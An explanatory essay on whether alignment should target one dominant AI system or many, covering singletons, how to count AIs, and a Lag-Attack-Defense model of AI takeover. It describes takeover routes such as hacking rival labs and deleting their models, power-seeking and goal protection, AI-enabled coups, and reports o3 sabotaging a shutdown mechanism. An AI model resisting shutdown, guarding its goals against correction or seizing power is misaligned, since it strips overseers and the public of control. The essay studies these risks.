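# One dominant AI system or many: when alignment should focus on a single system

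## One dominant system and many systems: the terms defined

AI alignment is research on how to get AI systems to try to do what people want. Much of it focuses on a simple case in which one person or organisation gives instructions to one powerful AI system. People often defend that focus by predicting that one AI system will eventually become so powerful that nobody can stop it, and that its goals will then decide how things turn out for everyone. Critics expect rival companies and governments to run many AI systems for people who want different things, and they doubt that the overall result will be good even if each system behaves well.

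This disagreement is partly about technology and economics and partly about words, since "aligned", "dominate" and even "one system" have had several meanings in the debate.

### Alignment and principals

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Like that assistant, an aligned system may still misread a message and book the wrong flight, because the definition requires it only to try, not to succeed. The operator also need not deserve help, so an AI system that does its best for a swindler is aligned with the swindler.

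An AI system's principal is the person or institution on whose behalf it acts. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is a principal, and so is a hospital that has an AI system draw up its rota. Institutions raise a difficulty because their members may disagree. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats an institution as one party if it is organised enough that an AI system could model it as a single human. The paper leaves open when an institution meets this condition, though a company whose founders are suing each other probably does not.

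Some writers use "alignment" for the much larger aim of developing and using AI in ways that fit human values generally. In a later survey of research areas, Critch considers this aim important but prefers another name for it, such as "humanitarian AI governance". In earlier work, he and Krueger had allowed humanity as a whole to take the operator's place in Christiano's definition. The narrow sense is more useful for the question of one system or many. If alignment meant that AI serves humanity well, a world full of aligned systems would be good by definition, and it would make no sense to ask whether it might go wrong.

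### Singletons, decisive advantages, and one pole or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart would qualify. Bostrom would also count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to share the same basic values. A singleton may contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does.

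A dominant system is an AI system with enough power that no other actor can stop it from carrying out its plans. A singleton can exist without one, as it would in a world republic with millions of AI systems, none of them able to defy the law.

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Historical examples are hard to find. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to those conquests. The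 same participant suggested the United States when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have taken over that way.

The American case also illustrates the difference between having an advantage and using it. If the United States did have the means to dominate the world, it did not use them, and no singleton followed. A catastrophe does not require a decisive advantage, since an AI system could wreck civilisation and destroy itself in the process.

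An outcome is unipolar when one very powerful AI actor shapes the future, for instance because one laboratory's system can disable every rival's data centres. It is multipolar when several such actors compete or cooperate. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. For example, three governments and a dozen companies might run systems of similar strength, and trade with, spy on and sign treaties with one another. The AI systems in such a world, together with their users, owners and rules, make up an ecosystem, and the outcome depends on how all of these interact.

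### A forecast, a preference and a research choice

Someone who says alignment should focus on one system may be making a forecast (one system will dominate), stating a preference (one system should dominate), or defending a research choice (aligning one system is the best thing to work on). People often shift between these claims, but someone can hold any one of them without the others.

Bostrom's paper has separate sections on whether a singleton will form and whether one would be good. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international bodies. A singleton could end arms races and other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. But if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, and there would be no neighbour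 to overtake it, take in its emigrants or offer a better model.

A person can also prefer a singleton without expecting one. They may believe that only a singleton could stop a dangerous arms race, but that rival powers will never allow one. Others prefer many systems. In a 2007 talk that a member of Grace's reading group transcribed, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro hoped for a "large ecology of intelligent agents and humans" living under a common constitution. AI systems would monitor one another, because humans would be too slow to do it. He was proposing something to build and did not predict that it would come about unaided.

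Researchers can focus on aligning a single system without predicting that one system will dominate, as Christiano's work shows. In the 2014 discussion, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but he thought such a sudden, unanticipated change was not too likely. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Four years later, he still framed alignment as a relation between one AI system and one operator. These views are consistent, because even if there are thousands of systems, each will still need to try to do what somebody wants. Critch gives another reason to start with one system. He thinks understanding how one person deals with one system is a good first step towards understanding many of each, though far from sufficient.

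The forecast that one system will dominate is also not enough to determine which research to do. Someone who accepts it might decide that the urgent work is political, and try to settle who will instruct that system or to prevent anyone from building it. Further premises are therefore needed to get from the forecast to the conclusion that single-system research should take priority over everything else. Evidence against the forecast removes one argument for that research, but others remain.

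### What counts as one system

The claim that one system will dominate is unclear until "one system" is defined. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, open *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a crowd of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. They ask how many AI actors the story contains, and there is no obvious answer.

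For example, a developer might train one model and run a thousand copies of it for different customers. Two of the copies might happen to represent the buyer and the seller in the same negotiation.

One way to count systems is by weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer uses to run the model. All thousand copies have the same weights, so they count as one system. Jan Kulveit, in *The Pando Problem*, thinks this is probably the most common way of counting in AI safety, where people ask whether "the model" could escape from a data centre. It works well for repairs, because every copy shares any flaw in the weights, and a developer who retrains the weights and replaces the old ones changes every copy. It works badly for the negotiation, because it leaves out what both customers care about, which is that one copy is pushing the price down and the other is pushing it up.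 Kulveit also observes that the same weights can support very different characters, one polite and helpful, another mischievous and sneaky.

Running copies seem easier to count, at one for each of the thousand customers, but a single conversation can move among chips in several data centres, so no piece of hardware corresponds to it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of their conversation. Some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation. Chalmers would say that one individual continues through the switch, whereas Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour counting one for each model. If the developer's service switches models in this way, they would count more than a thousand individuals for the thousand customers.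 These philosophers are asking where a mind might be, not who has power, but they do distinguish being alike from being one individual. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) also makes this distinction, since on its account two systems can realise the same "functional self" and remain two candidates for moral concern.

Counting by company groups the thousand copies with everything else the developer runs. This makes some sense because the developer can update or withdraw all of these systems. But customers give the daily instructions, and a customer's team may mix models from several companies. For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues want what they call thin identity, which ties each action of an AI system to a responsible human. For the thousand copies, that means a thousand customers, all supplied by one developer.

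The remaining candidate is the coordinated group. Arbel and colleagues call the matching idea thick identity, which counts agents by their shared goals. They illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. By the same test, the thousand copies are a thousand agents if each pursues only its own customer's task. They are one agent if each would let its customer down to serve a goal they all share, and they could also fall into clusters.

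It is uncertain which of these is true of present models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt described the machine as hosting the only copy of the model. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The evidence is thin, because the same prompt also included a warning that the model would never run again, which might have raised resistance by itself.

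*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on five accounts of what "I" refers to, including the weight file, the single instance and the whole model family, to test whether their behaviour changes with the account. If it does, retraining could also change how many agents the thousand copies amount to. Kulveit adds that similar systems might coordinate without exchanging a message, because each can treat its own likely choice as evidence of what the others will do. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to stage a real sword fight between them, which is hard because one brain controls both hands. The buyer and the seller in the negotiation might have reason to worry about something similar.

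When assessing dominance, it is best to treat a coordinated group of AIs as one system, because others would have to stop a plan and whatever is carrying it out. A developer whose model serves nine-tenths of all customers has a dominant system only if the copies would act on one plan and nobody could prevent them. Members of a coordinated group need not share weights or an owner, and their joint abilities might exceed those of any single member, a possibility known as patchwork AGI.

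Critch and Krueger use "AI system" more loosely, for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, which suits their aim of covering every way AI might end human life. They call AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it. A mass of competing machines with no common plan could be prepotent without containing a dominant system, and aligning any one of those machines would leave the rest unchanged.

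### The grid of human parties and AI systems

Critch and Krueger sort situations by the number of human parties delegating work and the number of AI systems they delegate it to, always listing the number of humans first. Critch later assigned existing research areas to the simplest arrangement in which each applies.

| Arrangement | Example | Research areas Critch places there |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A doctor has one assistant summarise patient notes | Preference learning, interpretability, side-effect minimisation, human-robot interaction |
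| Single/multi | A firm has a team of agents write a program | None |
| Multi/single | A divided city council directs one planning system | Fairness, computational social choice |
| Multi/multi | Rival traders each run their own trading agents | Accountability |

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and computational social choice is the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision. The cell was empty in 2020, when few customers had a team of AI agents to direct.

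A case's place on the grid depends on where one draws the boundary. Each customer with one of the thousand copies is a single/single case. Customers who together press the developer to change the model's behaviour are a multi/single case, and the whole market is multi/multi.

A situation can also shift from one case to another. Critch and Krueger understand why researchers begin with single/single, since it is conceptually simpler and making an AI system do what even one human wants is still difficult. But they doubt that the world would stay in that case for long after someone built a powerful system. Outsiders would seek a share of control, and the creators might disagree over how to use the system, so one human party would become several. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to reproduce the system, so one AI system would become many.

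### The position in late 2026

By that description, the world is already multi/multi. In May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, with heavily overlapping margins of error. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Comparisons of released models would not show a lead that a developer had kept private.

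Agents now also work in large teams. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, can direct up to a hundred sub-agents on one task. Its weights are open, so anyone with enough hardware can run such a team, and Moonshot cannot recall the model.

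## The argument for aligning the one system that will dominate

Today's leading AI systems are closely matched, but one of their successors might leave the rest behind. Someone who expects this can argue that alignment research should concentrate on that system:

1. One AI system will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its goals will then settle how things turn out.
3. It will be able to contain or reshape every other AI system, so it will matter little whether the others are aligned.
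4. Work that people do beforehand can affect its goals.

Therefore alignment work should target that system.

The forecast in the first line depends on how large the leader's head start is and how quickly the leader can widen it. The rest of the argument could fail even if that forecast is right.

### How the argument developed

In November 1998, Bostrom told a mailing list that he was still looking for a really good definition of "singleton". He was thinking more of efficiency on a global scale than of a single mind. For instance, a singleton would avoid the wasteful race to colonise space that the economist Robin Hanson had modelled.

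By 2005 Bostrom had early versions of the first and third premises. He suggested that whoever gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that affected the leader's own security. The resulting singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. But he was writing about possible world orders and drew no conclusions about what AI researchers should work on.

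Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people must cooperate in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A local strategy needs one capable and well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. For AI, he thought the choice depended on whether there would be a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He pointed out that humans ended up with all the technology, despite being close relatives of chimpanzees, because they got there a little earlier. If AI has a similar threshold, people need to build a friendly AI only once and in one place, but they must get it right at the first attempt, before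 anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. If none came, he thought researchers could switch to making the majority of AI systems friendly, and he expected their earlier technical work to leave them better off. This position is easier to defend than the numbered argument because it recommends preparing for a dominant system without requiring certainty that there will be one.

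Hanson doubted that the first mover would gain so much. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and debated it at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway improvement in AI, would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He added that this probably proved little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

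In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a dominant AI system's goals would probably be bad for people unless someone took care in shaping them. He reasoned that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing it, both of which it could do if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

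In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge restates the whole argument, which he calls "AI monotheism", to compare it with the alternatives. As he describes it, everything depends on aligning the one system that will be in control, and there is only one chance to do it. He himself leans weakly against expecting the very fast self-improvement that many versions of the forecast assume.

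Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the forecast than his critics sometimes suppose. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares find it plausible that a single AI will dominate, but consider it "a hard call". In another part, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they guess that there is a gap between present AI and superintelligence like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and that one system will cross it first. They point out that small differences can matter a great deal. A nuclear reaction that produces 0.98 new neutrons for each old one peters out, while one that produces 1.02 explodes.

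Yudkowsky and Soares add that their case does not need such a gap, since it would make little difference to people whether one AI or a group carried out a plan to take power. Several AIs might also merge, or jointly build a successor that pursues a mix of their goals. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson finds it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge. If he is right, the number of systems matters more than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

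### Whether its goals would settle the outcome

A dominant system could change almost anything, but its goals might lead it to change very little. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that only guarantees security and carries out a few other minimal tasks of government, so quietly that people hardly notice it. It might prevent wars but still let one country become rich while another stays poor. Predicting how people would live under it would require knowing much more than its goals.

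The premise also requires those goals to last, and they might. A system with a goal has a reason to protect it, because a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the original one. Software is also easy to preserve, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that religions and political institutions have survived for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and that AI could let a regime copy itself in the same way.

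But people have read the same constitution very differently at different times, and an AI system that keeps learning might come to understand its instructions in new ways too. A system that improves itself also has to ensure that each more capable successor it designs shares its goals, which is the same problem its own developers faced. It may be better at solving this problem than they were, but it could make a mistake that none of its later versions would want to correct.

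A dominant system could also change through its copies. Suppose that it leaves one copy in charge of each continent, and that each goes on learning from the people and problems it meets. After some decades, the copies might disagree about how to divide the world's energy. Millidge worries about a similar process among competing AIs. He argues that even random changes in their values would almost always take them further from human values. A dominant system has no outside rivals, but the copies most eager to multiply might still crowd out the others. Bostrom argues that a singleton could respond by deliberately altering which kinds of agent do well within it.

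Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by defining a growing mass of AI machinery as "a single AI" so long as its parts are not seriously competing with one another. Copies that fight over energy are then no longer one AI. This definition protects the second premise but weakens the first, because a system with a million copies would have to keep them all working together to count as the dominant one.

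If goals can drift, researchers still have reason to work on the dominant system, but giving it good goals at the start is not enough. They would also want it to pass those goals on accurately, or to let people correct it later. These two aims conflict to some extent, because a system that protects its goals from change will also protect any mistakes in them.

### What other systems can do before one dominates

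In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave a reason for disregarding weaker systems. Some developers might build AIs that choose not to improve beyond a fixed point, but these AIs would not change the outcome if they could neither defeat an unrestricted AI nor prevent someone from building one. He compared this to drawing cards from a deck until a superintelligence turns up, whether it is the ace of hearts or the ace of clubs.

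He also thought the winner might act too quickly for anyone to respond. In one imaginary scenario he described, a fast AI works out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by courier, and about a week later has machines that build with individual atoms.

The comparison with cards works only if weaker systems can do nothing about the stronger one. That is true by definition once a system is dominant, but before then the other systems can affect who wins. Millidge thinks a leading system's quickest route to dominance would be to break into rival laboratories' computers, where it could delete their models or plant errors that are hard to find. But the rivals would have their own AI security engineers, which might be only slightly less capable. A biological attack on the rivals' staff would also meet resistance, and the defenders would have the advantage of working openly. He expects slower methods,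 such as winning elections or buying up all the computing power, to take longer than a lead of a few months.

So the alignment of the runners-up could matter a great deal. A laboratory's security agents may keep the leader out if they do what the laboratory wants, but they might let it in if they have other goals.

Weaker systems can also affect how the dominant system turns out. An AI assistant that writes training code or grades a new model's answers can pass on its own faults. If the new model later becomes dominant, its goals will depend partly on how well its developers aligned the assistant.

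People can use weaker systems to gain power, too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a group might take over a country or an AI company with the help of AI of intermediate ability. By the time superintelligence arrived, the group would own it, and nobody else could ask it to restore the old balance of power. They expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI can more easily help willing humans who already have some power than take power starting from none. A government that believed a rival was about to win might also attack while it still could.

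### Whether earlier work can reach the right system

The fourth premise has a mixed record. As Millidge points out, almost nobody predicted what today's language models would be like, and most earlier alignment research does not obviously apply to them. He thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would not have known where to begin if asked to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its precursors. But after several years of trial and error on earlier models, developers found techniques that worked reasonably well.

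Alignment work seems most likely to carry over to a dominant system when researchers do it on similar systems. Even then, a model that cannot seize power gives developers little evidence of what it would do if it could, and they cannot test in advance how a system would behave as ruler of the world. Developers may therefore be unable to rely on trial and error when the stakes are highest.

Another problem is that nobody knows in advance which system will dominate. It might come from the current leader, a company now in fourth place, or a government project that few people have heard of. Even if everyone knew which developer would win, that developer probably would not have built the winning system yet.

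Suppose five developers are equally likely to build the dominant system, and researchers must choose how to spend a year. They could work on one developer's models and lower its system's risk of misalignment by ten percentage points. Since that developer has a one-in-five chance of building the dominant system, the risk that the dominant system is misaligned falls by two points. Or they could work on a more general method that lowers the risk by five points for any developer that uses it. If four of the five adopt it, the risk that the dominant system is misaligned falls by four points.

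The expected reduction in risk from an alignment method is the sum of *p* × *a* × *r* over all developers, where *p* is the chance that a developer builds the dominant system, *a* is the chance that the developer then uses the method, and *r* is how much the method reduces the risk if used. Researchers who work on one developer's system may achieve a larger *r*, but their work doesn't reduce the risk if another developer builds the dominant system.

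The time a method takes to apply also matters, because a delay can change which developer builds the dominant system. Suppose the general method takes so long that each of its four users now has only a one-in-ten chance of building that system, and the developer that ignored the method has a six-in-ten chance. The benefit then falls from four points to two, and it could even become negative if that developer is also the most careless in other ways. A slightly less effective method that takes only a week might do more good.

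Some people would rather help a careful developer win, and so raise its *p*. Millidge explains that if the winner fails to align its system, it does not help that the runner-up could have aligned its own. He thinks this approach is largely the stated strategy of the leading Western laboratories, which try to solve alignment while sacrificing only as much safety as the race requires. They cannot easily tell how much that is, since none knows exactly how far ahead the others are. Each may also regard itself as the careful developer, in which case they all speed up.

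Given the identification problem, the argument implies that researchers should look for methods that every leading developer is able and likely to use, rather than choose one system and align it. These methods would be useful even if no system ever became dominant.

### Aligned with whom?

Suppose all four premises are true and alignment research succeeds completely, so the dominant system does exactly what its principal wants. If that principal is the head of a company who wants to rule the world for life, the system will help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers the extreme case in which one person has millions of superintelligent AI systems, all helping that person seize power. Each of these systems would be aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its principal wants.

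Some of the argument's defenders have understood alignment in a wider sense. Yudkowsky used "friendly AI" to mean AI whose effects would be good for humanity, and he treated the choice of its aim as a separate problem. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed, roughly, that it should do what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It is hard to deny that a system with power over everyone should be aligned in this wider sense. But the task then includes deciding what would be good for everyone, and engineers cannot settle that by making a system follow instructions more reliably.

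The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also expects power to end up with very few AI systems, and he concludes that the public should have a say in what those systems value. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he hoped for democratic processes to decide those values and for international agreements that governments could enforce by checking computer hardware. He put the chance of such a future at roughly 25 to 30%.

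Soares would prefer that nobody build the system. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. The central claim of his book with Yudkowsky, as quoted in *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, applies to a superintelligence built by "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", if it uses anything like current techniques. On that view, knowing which company will win would not help, because none of them knows how to align what it is trying to build.

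Kokotajlo and Soares both take the possibility of dominance seriously, and neither concludes that alignment research is all that is needed. That conclusion would require comparing alignment research with the alternatives. Suppose a good outcome requires the dominant system to be aligned with its principal and the principal to use it well. If these are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of a good outcome is 25%. Raising either one to 60% brings it to 30%. But if the chance of alignment is already 90% and the chance of a decent principal is only 30%, raising the first by five percentage points adds 1.5 points to the chance of a good outcome, while raising the second by five adds 4.5. We cannot infer from the forecast of a dominant system which of these cases we are in, or how hard either chance would be to raise.

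### The all-or-nothing view

Some people think alignment should come first no matter how many AI systems there turn out to be. In a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common view among those who expect superintelligence. On this view, either developers fail to align it and humanity permanently loses power, or they succeed and people use it to solve all their other problems. Preparing for anything else would therefore not help in either case.

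MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view. They expect AI to produce about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, which would leave institutions very little time for important decisions. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

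They agree that people can leave some problems until later. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today may be wasting effort if AI will soon do it far better. But other problems, such as new biological weapons or an attempt to seize power with less advanced AI, will arrive before an aligned superintelligence exists to help.

In other cases the problem comes later, but the chance to deal with it comes early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials who take office now may still be in office when superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and they note that the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Rules made before the intelligence explosion could still be in force when companies have robots that can mine asteroids.

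Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner no longer has a reason to make them. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will share.

This is a good reason to negotiate early, but a winner with a dominant system would have little reason to keep its promise, and nobody could force it to. The two countries would need a way to build the agreement into their AI systems and to check that it was there. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make such binding commitments possible. If so, the agreement would depend on progress in alignment, because each side would have to be sure that the other's system would obey it even if that system's own government ordered otherwise.

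A defender of the all-or-nothing view can also reply that plans for sharing the benefits are useful only if alignment succeeds. Someone who gives alignment a one-in-twenty chance should value such plans at a twentieth of what they would be worth if success were certain. This reply applies less to preparations for the period before superintelligence, since people could use weaker systems to take over a country whether or not anyone later succeeds in aligning superintelligence.

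To prevent extreme concentrations of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for one system to get far ahead of the others. The numbered argument is about preparing for a dominant system, but people may still be able to make one less likely.

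## The conditions under which one system would come to dominate

A developer whose AI system is three months ahead of all others can sell a better product for three months. To become dominant, the system would have to use that time to do something its rivals could never reverse. Whether it could depends on how far behind they are, how quickly it can disable them, and how quickly they can protect themselves.

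### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model from these quantities, with two AI systems that can plan and that seek power. Each system goes through a takeoff, which begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence in place.

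The model uses four lengths of time:

- *T*, the takeoff time, which is the same for both systems
- *L*, the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- *A*, the time the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- *D*, the time the follower needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence

Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can complete its attack at time *T* + *A*. The follower starts *L* later, so its defence is not ready until *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

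*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

*T* appears on both sides, so it cancels:

*A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time does not affect how far behind the follower finishes, because a slow takeoff delays both systems equally. A follower that starts twenty days late will finish twenty days late, whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years.

The follower has to defend much faster than the leader attacks. If the lag is 20 days and an attack takes 30, the follower has only ten days to build its defence. If the lag is longer than the attack, the follower is still in its takeoff when the attack finishes, and even an instant defence would be too late. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins even without a lag.

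These last two cases are useful because someone can judge which time is longer without knowing any of them exactly. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, a forecaster expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days. The forecaster gives a 92% chance that either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack, so the chance that one system prevails is at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the outcome depends on the exact numbers.

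They treat the three times as random, each with a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve). In their first example, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. If the times vary independently, *L* + *D* − *A* is normally distributed with a mean of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. The leader wins whenever *L* + *D* − *A* is above zero. Since zero is about 17 standard deviations below the mean, the probability that one system prevails is almost 1.

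In the second example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The mean of *L* + *D* − *A* is now −12 and its standard deviation is about 4.4. The leader needs a result at least 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

The near-certainty in both examples comes partly from the small standard deviations. Nobody can predict the lag between two future AI systems to within a few days. If the lag in the second example had a standard deviation of 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 13%.

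The model covers only conflict between AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think an attempt to disempower humanity would look more like a conventional war, and that lag and takeoff time don't naturally apply to people. But a system that had disabled every rival AI would still have to deal with armies, and with engineers who could cut off its electricity, before it became dominant.

### Whether the leader would attack

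In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allow it to choose. Suppose it thinks an attack would succeed with probability *p*, and it values victory at *V*, a failed attack at *F* and not attacking at *N*. If it maximises expected value, it attacks when *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, which is the same as

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

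With *V* = 100, *N* = 60 and *F* = 0, it attacks only if it is more than 60% sure of winning. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, *N* equals *F* and any chance of success is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than the alternatives, because a rival left alone may get in the leading system's way, or overtake it and attack. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. But they assume that the system seeks power. If the leading system is aligned, its principal decides whether to attack. Directors of a company that could wipe its competitors' computers might decide against it for fear of prison, while a president who expects a rival country to strike first might order an attack.

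The leader may also not know that it is leading. A follower's attack on a leader that chooses to defend succeeds only if *L* + *A* < *D*, and the follower has no defence while it prepares the attack. A system that might be the follower therefore has good reason to defend itself first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several systems would be safer for people than one, suggest making each AI less certain of its rivals' abilities.

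But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to settle a dispute by bargaining, because they cannot judge each other's strength. The model does not include bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a follower would gain nothing by making concessions, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. They accept that a leader might keep an agreement if it gained enough from trade.

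The leader also has to beat every rival. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four is 66%. But the chances may not be independent. If all four rivals protect their models with the same security software, one flaw in that software could let the leader into every laboratory. A fifth rival with the same software would then do little to lower the leader's chance of beating them all.

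### Whether attacks are final

In the model, a successful attack disables a rival forever, and a completed defence protects it forever. Neither assumption is very realistic. A laboratory whose weights an attacker has deleted might restore them from a securely stored copy, so the attack would only delay it, and dominance would be less likely than in the model. A laboratory that repairs every known flaw today may have a new one next month, so a leader that fails once could try again, which would make dominance more likely.

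A rival government may also be able to retaliate after losing its AI systems, for example with nuclear-armed submarines. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy explained that these submarines are hard to find because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them.

AI might eventually change this. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, navies would have sensors that planners had not expected for another ninety years, and the United States would still be using submarines it had designed for the old rate of progress. An AI system would need an advance like this, or another way to prevent retaliation, before it could safely attack a nuclear power.

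The balance between attack and defence also depends on how much each side spends. Suppose a computer network has a hundred hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender can each afford to find one at random. The defender will find the attacker's flaw only one time in a hundred. But a defender that can afford to find and repair all hundred flaws will keep the attacker out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this point from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study international security. Cheap AI could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

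Defending against newly found weaknesses can take months, even for two of the most capable AI developers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Newer standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now, but will instead do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

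The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and nobody can work out an attack time from what they have published. But if an AI system could turn such a weakness into a decisive attack within weeks, *D* would be longer than *A*, and the system would need no lead.

The case also involves early defence, which the model omits. *D* starts only when the follower has completed its takeoff, but people can begin much earlier with the tools they have. If this early work saves the follower *H* days, the leader needs *A* < *L* + *D* − *H*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders this kind of head start, especially through software that finds and repairs flaws automatically.

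### Unequal takeoffs

Takeoff time cancels only if both takeoffs last equally long. If the leader's takes *T*₁ and the follower's takes *T*₂, the condition becomes

*A* < *L* + *D* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁).

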